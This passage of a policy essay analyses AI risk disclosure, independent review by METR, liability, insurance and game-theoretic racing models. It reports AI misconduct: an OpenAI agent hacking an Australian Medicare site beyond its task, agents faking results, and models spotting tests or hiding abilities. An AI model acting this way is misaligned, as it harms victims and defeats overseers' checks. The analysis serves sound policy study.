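In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout similarly distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's buyers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Buyers' ignorance matters for the first kind, and better information can help. For catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, Trout finds that markets provide too little discipline.

Information about catastrophic risk therefore needs to be paired with a way to hold developers accountable. A court can use a developer's test results to decide whether it was negligent, a regulator can use them to order a delay, and voters can use them to demand a regulator. Without any of these, a developer could publish an alarming result and lose very little.

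### When the developer does not know either

A developer may know no more than anyone else about the risk from its model, or it may misread what it knows.

| Problem | What the developer believes | What outsiders believe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetry | 3% | 1% | Disclosure |
| Shared ignorance | 1%, because no test can detect the danger | 1% | Research |
| Overconfidence | 1%, although its own results point to 3% | 1% | An outside judge who can see the results |

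Much about AI is unknown even to its developers. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Publishing this admission was useful, but it didn't make anyone better at detecting those abilities.

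Some of what developers don't know is easier to discover. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic revealed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safety filter relating to chemical and biological weapons. A rule requiring monthly filter checks might have led the company to find and report the gap sooner, whereas a disclosure rule alone could not have made it report a gap it was unaware of.

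A duty to disclose can discourage developers from looking for flaws. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of revealing a flaw, and a regulator would make the developer spend $2 billion fixing any flaw it reported. If the fix is worth only $1 billion to the developer, it loses $1 billion whenever the test finds a flaw. It therefore expects to lose $200 million by running the test and nothing by skipping it. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. The law should therefore require developers to run the test as well as report what it finds.

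Overconfidence is a different problem, because the evidence exists but the developer draws the wrong conclusion from it. Trout expects it in a young industry with many start-ups and optimistic founders, and also points to the *winner's curse*. Suppose the true risk is 3%, and five developers estimate it at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Their average is right, but the developer that estimates 1% is the most likely to go ahead, so the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. Publishing that developer's conclusion would not help. Someone else has to examine the evidence, and preferably be able to act on it.

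### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The non-profit METR has tried to be such a judge. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

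A second review, in October, examined the risk that Anthropic's models might pursue their own aims in high-stakes settings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

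Two of METR's findings correspond to different problems. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is an information asymmetry, and readers of the public report would have been too optimistic. METR also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is closer to shared ignorance, which Anthropic could not fix by publishing the full report.

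Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it would give a METR team more access, much like an employee's, so that evaluators would understand its systems nearly as well as the company does. It said it could not publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive.

The first results appeared in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret many of the removed items, which had several plausible meanings.

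The public had already received a simplified account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in its public August report that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3.

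METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic set for itself. Outsiders who knew only that Anthropic had such a threshold might have felt safer than they should have.

METR's independence also has limits. For an evaluation in September, METR (2026) worked without pay but let Anthropic review and edit the summary. For the October review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even an unused veto matters, because the public cannot tell how many reviews are missing. If a company blocks its three worst reviews out of ten, the public sees only the seven good ones, which is Akerlof's problem again. The November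 terms were better, because if Anthropic removed evidence, METR could at least disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence.

METR cannot delay a release, so its findings matter only if somebody else acts on them. Its October review does not seem to have deterred investors, who bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares a month later. This is weak evidence of indifference, since METR had judged the current risk to be low, but it fits the prediction that investors care mainly about losses they would bear themselves.

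### The breach in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Somebody had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another agency, it hacked into the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

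Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The delay had three parts, with different causes.

| Period | Length | Reason for the delay | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not recorded the breach | Better monitoring of its agents |
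| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | A deadline for reporting |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The agency had the email, but the prime minister's office did not know | A contact who could act at once |

A disclosure law would have directly shortened only the second period. OpenAI reviewed billions of test and training runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August, so it may have known slightly earlier. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account. OpenAI has accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Australia's acting prime minister met Sam Altman in early September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

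The first period was nearly twice as long, and it was a failure of care. If OpenAI had not looked through its old records, Australia might never have learned of the breach. Lawmakers should therefore punish late reports more heavily than incidents that companies find and report themselves, or companies will have a reason not to look for incidents.

The third period was the government's fault. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw it almost 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. If governments require prompt warnings, they also need to have staff ready to receive them.

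News of the breach led the government to set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. No customer had to switch to another developer for this to happen. Voters and ministers cared because the agent had attacked their own country's systems, and the government had the power to respond.

### Auditors, insurers, buyers and investors

Tomei and colleagues are more hopeful about markets, though they do not claim that markets alone can protect the public. They propose four ways for information to influence developers: insurers could set premiums according to risk, auditors could certify good practice, large buyers could write safety into their contracts, and investors could examine a company before investing.

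Their formula for an investment shows both the strength of the idea and its limit:

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

An investment's risk-adjusted value is RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. Suppose an AI project has an expected return of $100 million, with σ at $80 million and λ at 0.5. It is then worth $60 million to the investor. If good disclosure cut σ to $40 million, the project would be worth $80 million, so a safe developer would have a reason to let people see its work.

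But E(X) counts only the investor's own returns and, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out harm to others unless somebody adds it. If the project also created $1 billion of expected harm to the public, the formula would still give $80 million. They also observe that λ falls during a wave of enthusiasm for AI, so investors worry least about risk when they invest the most.

Insurance has worked better for commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, where owners have replaced their roofs to get lower premiums. But insurers can inspect roofs, and roofs seldom all fail on the same day. Many companies build on the same few AI models, so a single flaw could hurt them all at once. If 1,000 companies each had an independent 1% chance each year of losing $10 million, an insurer could expect about $100 million of claims in most years. If they all depended on one model with a 1% chance of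 failing each year, the insurer would usually owe nothing but occasionally owe $10 billion.

Large buyers may do more, because they suffer directly when an agent does bad work. Suppose an independent tester published how often AI agents cheat on their tasks, for example by faking a result, and found that the worst cheated in 60% of runs and the best in 1%.

Customers should care about a difference that large. If a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a month and each instance of cheating costs $50 to find and correct, cheating would cost the company $30,000 a month with the worst agent and $500 with the best. The gap would be smaller if ordinary work gave agents less incentive to cheat than the tests do.

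If market discipline works, the agents that cheat most should lose business customers or become cheaper, and developers should try to improve those agents. Developers might also train their agents to behave well only in the published tests, so the tester would have to keep changing the tests.

Even a strong response from customers would be little evidence about catastrophic risk. Cheating hurts the customer who pays for the work, so informed buyers have reason to punish it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare site were being run internally by OpenAI. Customers who switched to a developer because its products cheat less would give it no extra reason to secure its internal agents.

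### Standard safety records

*Catastrophic Liability*, by Aidan Kierans and colleagues, proposes that developers keep standard records of how they manage risk. The proposal would build on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers would record the trade-offs they made between safety and other aims and explain why they made them. They would also show how they dealt with emerging dangers, instead of only completing a checklist. A federal body could certify the records, and developers that joined could receive a cap on their liability as a reward.

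Kierans and colleagues argue that careful companies would gain from this. Courts can treat a voluntary standard as evidence of what a reasonable company does, so a developer that followed it could better defend itself against a negligence claim. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records can reduce a company's liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. They also point to aviation, where regulators require software makers to document each stage of their work and can audit the records. They think this has helped innovation because companies know what the law requires.

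The argument is convincing for developers that are already careful. A careless developer might prefer to keep no records, because a record showing that it considered three months of testing and rejected it over the $2 billion cost would be strong evidence for a plaintiff. The developers whose records matter most are therefore the least likely to keep them voluntarily, which is a good reason to make record-keeping compulsory.

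Aviation is also an easier case because engineers can state what flight software should do and test whether it does. Nobody can write a complete description of how a general-purpose AI model should behave, so good records can show that a developer followed a sensible process but not that the model is safe. The records would still help an outside judge spot overconfidence by comparing the developer's conclusion with the evidence it had at the time.

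A cap on liability would be a poor reward because, like the nuclear industry's cap, it would weaken the reason to prevent the largest disasters.

### Disclosure laws in late 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American disclosure law for the most capable models. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers. The largest fine is $1 million per violation.

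New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These fines are tiny next to the $2 billion cost of delaying a release, so both laws depend mostly on what courts, legislators and the public do with the information. The laws also let developers write their own plans. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker compliance plan that puts no binding limits on its internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Weaker plans are a predictable effect of making promises enforceable, because a company that can be fined for breaking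 its published plan has a reason to promise less in it.

SB 53 would probably not have made OpenAI report the Medicare breach, even though the company waited 29 days after recording it. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers cases involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. An agent that copies government files without hurting anyone seems to fall outside it. Reports also go to California's emergency office, not to the foreign government whose website was attacked. If lawmakers want to learn from near misses, they need a broader definition and a duty to warn the victim.

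The European Union's rules are stricter. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can show that they meet the act's requirements by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter must send regulators a report on each systemic-risk model and, in most cases, have outside evaluators test it. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the act still applies to it.

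Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. For a developer with $50 billion of revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, close to the $2 billion cost of the delay. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, so it can act on what it learns even if customers do not care.

Congress could still override the American state laws, as the House and Senate drafts of 2026 would. A leaked draft that Anthropic circulated would also replace significant parts of state law with federal rules, although Amodei says the company played a key role in passing SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Calvin objected that it would also make it very hard for the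 federal government to block a dangerous model. In that case, officials might learn more about the risks than they do now but have less power to act on them.

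## Why a developer may race even when it would rather slow down

A developer that would like to slow down may keep racing because it expects its rivals to. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, opens with this exchange. The remedy depends on how each developer would respond if it knew what its rivals would do.

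### Three games

Suppose two identical developers now face the three-month delay from the earlier example. Each can wait and test its model, or release it now. The tables show one developer's gain or loss in billions of dollars, compared with what it gets if both release now. As before, testing is worth $1 billion to the developer, and waiting costs it $2 billion if it waits alone or $0.5 billion if both wait. If it releases while its rival waits, it gains an extra $1 billion of business.

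| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 0.5 | −1 |
| Developer releases | 1 | 0 |

The developer does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. Its rival is in the same position, so both release, although each would gain $0.5 billion if both waited. Promises don't help, but a large enough fine for releasing early would. A fine of more than $0.5 billion would stop a developer from releasing while its rival waits, and a fine of more than $1 billion would make it wait even if its rival released.

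Now suppose that a developer that releases alone attracts criticism and government scrutiny, which cost it $0.8 billion.

| Stag hunt | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 0.5 | −1 |
| Developer releases | 0.2 | 0 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a hare alone. Here, a developer does best to wait if its rival waits and to release if its rival releases. Assurance that the rival will wait is therefore more useful to it than the threat of a fine.

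Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a condition for how much assurance is enough. If p is the chance that the rival waits, the developer should wait when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here a is the developer's payoff if both developers wait, b if it waits alone, c if it releases alone and d if both release. In this stag hunt, the developer should wait if it is more than 77% sure that its rival will. If a government compensated it for half of the $1 billion it loses by waiting alone, the threshold would fall to 63%. In the prisoner's dilemma, the developer does better by releasing even if it is certain that its rival will wait.

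In the third game, each developer is worth only $40 billion, so testing is worth only $0.4 billion to it.

| Deadlock | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| Developer releases | 1 | 0 |

Both developers now prefer racing to delaying together, so neither would agree to wait. The public would still gain $10 billion from each developer's testing, but only an outsider could bring about the delay, by charging the developers for the risk or ordering them to wait.

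If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said, their companies are not in a deadlock. Developers in either of the other two games would prefer a general pause to a general race, so the two men's answers do not show which of those games their companies are in. Knowing whether each company would secretly carry on if everyone else stopped would help distinguish the two.

Askell and colleagues point out that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. With the payoffs in the first table, a developer that cheats gains an extra $0.5 billion once, but loses $0.5 billion at every later decision if its rival stops cooperating. Cheating then loses money on average if, after each decision, the chance of another is more than 50%. But if a single release could settle the race for good, the rival would have no chance to retaliate.

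### Whether a charge for harm would end the race

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that competition reduces investment in safety even when liability, regulation and customers reward that investment. A company spends money on safety until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. Competition makes speed more valuable, so the company stops spending on safety sooner. Its rivals then fall behind and cut their own safety work to catch up. In the worst case, this continues until even the winner gains very little.

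The opposing view is that developers race mostly because they don't have to pay for the harm they risk to others. A developer that had to pay for all of it would race only when racing was worth the danger. In the example, a $10 billion charge for the risk would make a developer wait even if its rival released. Askell and colleagues themselves give this view some support. Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible reason is that the law and the market make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

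Even a charge that covered all the harm would leave some excessive racing. The developer loses $2 billion if it waits while its rivals don't, and $1.5 billion of that is business that moves to them. Those customers still get a model, so most of this is not a loss to society. Suppose the testing cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth $1.1 billion to everyone together. If society loses only the $0.5 billion of postponed revenue, the delay is worthwhile. But a developer charged for all the harm would weigh the $1.1 billion benefit against its own $2 billion loss and release now.

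In this example, competition causes a separate failure only for precautions worth between $0.5 billion and $2 billion. A precaution worth less than that doesn't justify the delay to society, and for one worth more, a full charge is enough to make the developer wait. Precautions against catastrophe can easily be worth more than $2 billion, so in principle the opposing view is right about most of them.

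Liability falls far short of making developers pay for all the harm they risk causing others. It doesn't cover harm beyond the value of the developer's assets or the danger a developer creates by provoking its rivals to hurry, and it may not apply to foreign developers. Askell and colleagues add that a sudden leap in capability could put one developer beyond the reach of both customers and courts. Existing liability rules therefore leave some of the damage from competition uncorrected.

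The damage also depends on how much a developer gains by being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. They say they are analyzing more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

### A race that each team enters with one choice

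*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of the trade-off between safety and speed. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

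A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", which measures how much a team gains by being first. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins safely, and if e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

The table applies their formulas with μ set to 2, so the largest possible gap in capability between teams is twice the advantage a team could gain by abandoning all precautions.

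| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A larger prize for being first increases the risk or leaves it at zero. Having more teams usually makes the race more dangerous too. But when teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only the weaker teams take risks and the winner of a large field is seldom weak. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

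Surprisingly, knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If two teams with enmity at 1 know nothing about capabilities, a team that gives up 0.1 of its safety raises its chance of winning by five percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ten points of risk. That averages to a five-point loss, which cancels the gain, so the team has no reason to cut its safety.

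A leader with a small advantage behaves very differently if the teams can see how far apart they are. Suppose it is 0.3 ahead. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by cutting its own to just under 0.2. To be sure of not losing, the leader must lower its safety to 0.3, where its rival can't overtake it even with no safety at all. The chance of disaster is then 70%. A leader that is a full point ahead can choose complete safety without losing, but close races are common enough that the average risk is 42%.

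When teams already know their own strength, learning about their rivals can lower the risk. With two teams and both μ and enmity at 0.5, it cuts the risk from 78% to 67%. Still, Armstrong and colleagues find the race safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', and suggest that teams might sometimes do well to keep their knowledge private. They also note that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement. The model cannot be used to compare these effects, because each team chooses once and cannot respond to the others.

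### A race in which rivals can respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. If it goes further, a catastrophe that ends both firms' profits can occur. The catastrophe's *hazard*, λ, is the rate per month at which it occurs if it has not occurred yet.

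Each firm's profit depends on its own capability, A, and its rival's, B:

profit = e^(αA − βB)

Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. The firms can either race at full speed or *pace*, which means advancing no faster than safety research. In an *equilibrium*, neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. If the hazard is the same at every point beyond the safe limit, there are three cases.

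| Hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

Suppose a month of full-speed progress raises a firm's profit by about 4% and lowers its rival's by about 3%, and safety research advances at half speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow about 0.5% a month faster, so racing benefits them when the hazard is below 0.5%. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses about 2% a month in profit growth, so it is still better off slowing down if the hazard is above 2%.

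When the hazard is low, the firms are in a deadlock. At a hazard of 0.4% a month, they would race even though the chance of catastrophe was nearly 5% a year. An agreement to slow down would not help, because neither firm wants one. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about their own profits, and note that firms would find it easier to pace if they took society's losses into account. The remedy in this case is to charge firms for the harm they do to others, as people who deny that racing is a separate market failure would expect.

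Between 0.5% and 2% a month, both firms prefer pacing, but each would profit from racing if its rival never responded. Without such responses, they would face a prisoner's dilemma. Because each can see the other's speed and start racing if the other does, cheating is unprofitable and the situation becomes a stag hunt. Pacing can then last without outside enforcement, but so can racing, because a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

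Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety research advanced at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the two limits would fall to 0.2% and 0.8% a month, because a firm would give up less by keeping to its pace. Public funding for safety research could therefore slow a race as well as make each model safer. But the firms have to start pacing before their capabilities get too far ahead of safety research. Capabilities that are already too advanced remain dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up, and if the gap is too large, the firms lose so much by waiting that they prefer to carry on.

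The model assumes that both firms know the hazard, but nobody does. If one firm believes the hazard is 0.3% a month and the other believes it is 1%, the first wants to race no matter what the second offers. A disagreement about the risk can therefore look like a failure to coordinate to an outsider.

### Whether rivals should see each other's progress

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so when one developer speeds up, its rivals may not find out for months. Fudenberg and Koh add such a lag to their September model. The table uses the figures above and assumes that firms discount future profits by 2% a month.

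| Hazard per month | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.6% | 4 months |
| 0.7% | 9 months |
| 1% | 24 months |
| 1.5% | 59 months |

A firm that cheats builds up a lead it never loses during the lag before its rival notices, so a long enough lag can make cheating worthwhile. Visibility matters most when the hazard is only just high enough for the firms to prefer pacing. At a hazard of 0.6% a month, cheating that stays hidden for half a year is enough to restart the race. At 2% or more, pacing can last however long the lag is, and below 0.5% no amount of visibility would help.

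Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator such as METR inside each company could shorten the lag. Their model treats systems as dangerous only after deployment, so it leaves out one reason to do this, which is that internal systems can also cause harm, as the agents behind the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches did.

This result and that of Armstrong and colleagues seem to conflict because the two models are about different kinds of knowledge. In the 2013 model, a team learns how capable its rivals are but cannot reward them for being careful, so it can only use this knowledge to cut its own safety when the race is close. In the 2026 model, a firm learns how its rival is behaving and can make its own restraint depend on that behavior. The 2026 model is a better guide to companies that watch each other for years, and the 2013 model to a final decision that leaves no time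 to respond. Inspectors who confirmed that a rival had slowed down, without revealing how close it was to the lead, would probably bring most of the benefit of sharing information with less of the danger.

But faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin*, a July 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, because the first to stop would fall far behind before its rival noticed. The paper then adds a chance that the rival is irrational and will never stop.

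In one of the paper's numerical examples, racing would bring disaster after a year on average, and each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The firms can stop together if news of whether a rival has stopped takes more than about 28 months to arrive. If it takes between about 7 and 28 months, a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so each prefers to let the other go first and neither stops. If it takes less than about 7 months, a firm does better to stop first and hope that its rival will follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse when trust is very low.

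### When a shared catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of a catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. In its model, two players compete to deploy a very powerful AI. The leader pays a cost I to deploy it, and the follower pays nothing. The AI is safe with probability π, in which case the leader takes the whole prize, V. Otherwise, a disaster occurs and each player loses D, whoever caused it.

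Leader's payoff = πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower's payoff = −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The player prefers to lead whenever the prize is greater than I/π.

Suppose that deployment costs $90 billion and has a 90% chance of being safe, and that a disaster would cost each player $2 trillion. Each player then prefers leading to following if the prize is worth more than $100 billion. But once the risk of disaster is counted, deploying the AI is profitable only if the prize is worth more than $322 billion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", where players race even though they expect a loss. If the prize is $200 billion, the leader expects to lose $110 billion and the follower $200 billion. A disaster ten times as costly would extend the region to prizes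 of up to $2.3 trillion without making either player less eager to lead.

The conclusion depends on leaving out a third possibility, that neither player deploys and neither loses anything. A player that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too, because deploying would lose it $110 billion. With a prize of $200 billion, this is a stag hunt, and the size of the disaster does matter. If a disaster cost each player less than $900 billion, deploying would be profitable even against a rival that waited. A larger disaster makes mutual restraint possible, much as a higher hazard does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

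Tan answers that models with cooperative outcomes describe players who have not started racing, while this one describes a race already under way, in which each player takes its rival's acceleration for granted. This assumption may hold for some races between governments, but it fits AI developers less well, since several of their leaders have said they would slow down if the others did. But Tan's model shows that if each developer is convinced the others will go ahead, more alarming warnings will not stop them.

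Warnings about a disaster could even speed developers up. If a developer thinks its own AI would be safe with 90% probability and its rival's with only 80%, it expects to reduce the risk to everyone by getting there first. If a disaster would cost the developer $2 trillion, that 10-point difference adds $200 billion to the value it places on getting there first, and a worse disaster would add more. Each developer can believe that its own AI would be the safer one.

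Tan's remedies make leading and following unequal again. If the leader alone had to pay a further $4 trillion after a disaster, it would take both players' losses into account and deploy only when the two together expected to gain. Tan accepts that no developer could pay that much, but smaller amounts help too. Liability of $1 trillion would raise the prize at which players start racing from $100 billion to $211 billion. A treaty guaranteeing the follower 41% of the prize would, in this example, delay deployment as much as the $4 trillion liability.

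The first remedy's success supports the view that charging for harm can stop a race. It works because whoever deploys the AI pays the charge, whereas everyone suffers the disaster. Tan's calculation leaves out the billions of people at risk besides the two players. The full charge, which would count the harm to them, would be much larger.

Tan expects verification to help early in a race but sees a risk near the end. Early on, a leader with proof that its rival is years away can test its system carefully. Near the end, a lagging player could learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and respond by deploying an unsafe system first. This danger resembles that of a close race in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Tan would therefore combine verification with giving the loser a share of the prize.

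### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They paired participants recruited online, each playing a company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Choosing unsafe development also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose safe development and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other player chose unsafe development.

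The game lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth on it had a 20% chance of ending. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 points, and players who tied split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players who lost the race faced no setback.

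Two players who were always safe would earn an average of 59 points each. If both were always unsafe, they would each average 61 points with the 10% maximum, 27 with the 60% maximum and 7 with the 90% maximum. Players therefore had good reason to prefer that both be safe in the 60% and 90% versions, but not in the 10% version.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Unsafe choices were no less common with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum. People's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

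The paper's title refers to a pattern that the researchers found afterwards in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The opponent's last move was the strongest predictor of a participant's next move. In a level race, if a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by 1.8 to 1.9. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After both players had chosen safe development, each step a participant was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out how participants had played in the first round. When the participant had just made an unsafe choice and the opponent a safe one, the estimate linked being ahead to slightly more unsafe play. The findings are better described as participants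 copying a rival than as participants reacting to falling behind.

The experiment fits a stag hunt, in which people take risks because they expect others to, and it gives some support to remedies based on assurance. But every participant had a rival, so it does not show how people would have behaved without one. Each setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment did not test how people race when a disaster would hit everybody. Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about that case.

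*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had AI language models play the same game and added races with three to five players. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern varied between models. Some models could recite the rules but not keep track of the score, so these results are poor evidence about whether more competitors make a real race more dangerous.

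### Whether racing is a mistake

In all these models, a player could gain by getting ahead of a cautious rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this assumption in *Against racing to AGI*, which is mainly about competition between states. They argue that a race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI at least as capable as the best people in every field) is against the interest of every racer, including the likely winner.

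Some critics of racing start from the prisoner's dilemma that they think its advocates have in mind. Each side scores 3 if neither races, 4 if it races alone, 0 if only its rival races and 2 if both do. The critics argue that these figures leave out most of the danger. A race makes it more likely that an AI with the wrong goals takes power, that someone misuses an obedient one, or that a country starts a war to stop its rival from winning. It could also weaken society through a series of smaller shocks, or lead people to hand over control gradually. These risks rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one must still address the others.

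They also doubt that the winner would gain as much as advocates expect, because being first to AGI may not let a country dominate the rest. They argue that a country that races encourages its rivals to race too, while cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, could bring most of the benefits at much lower risk.

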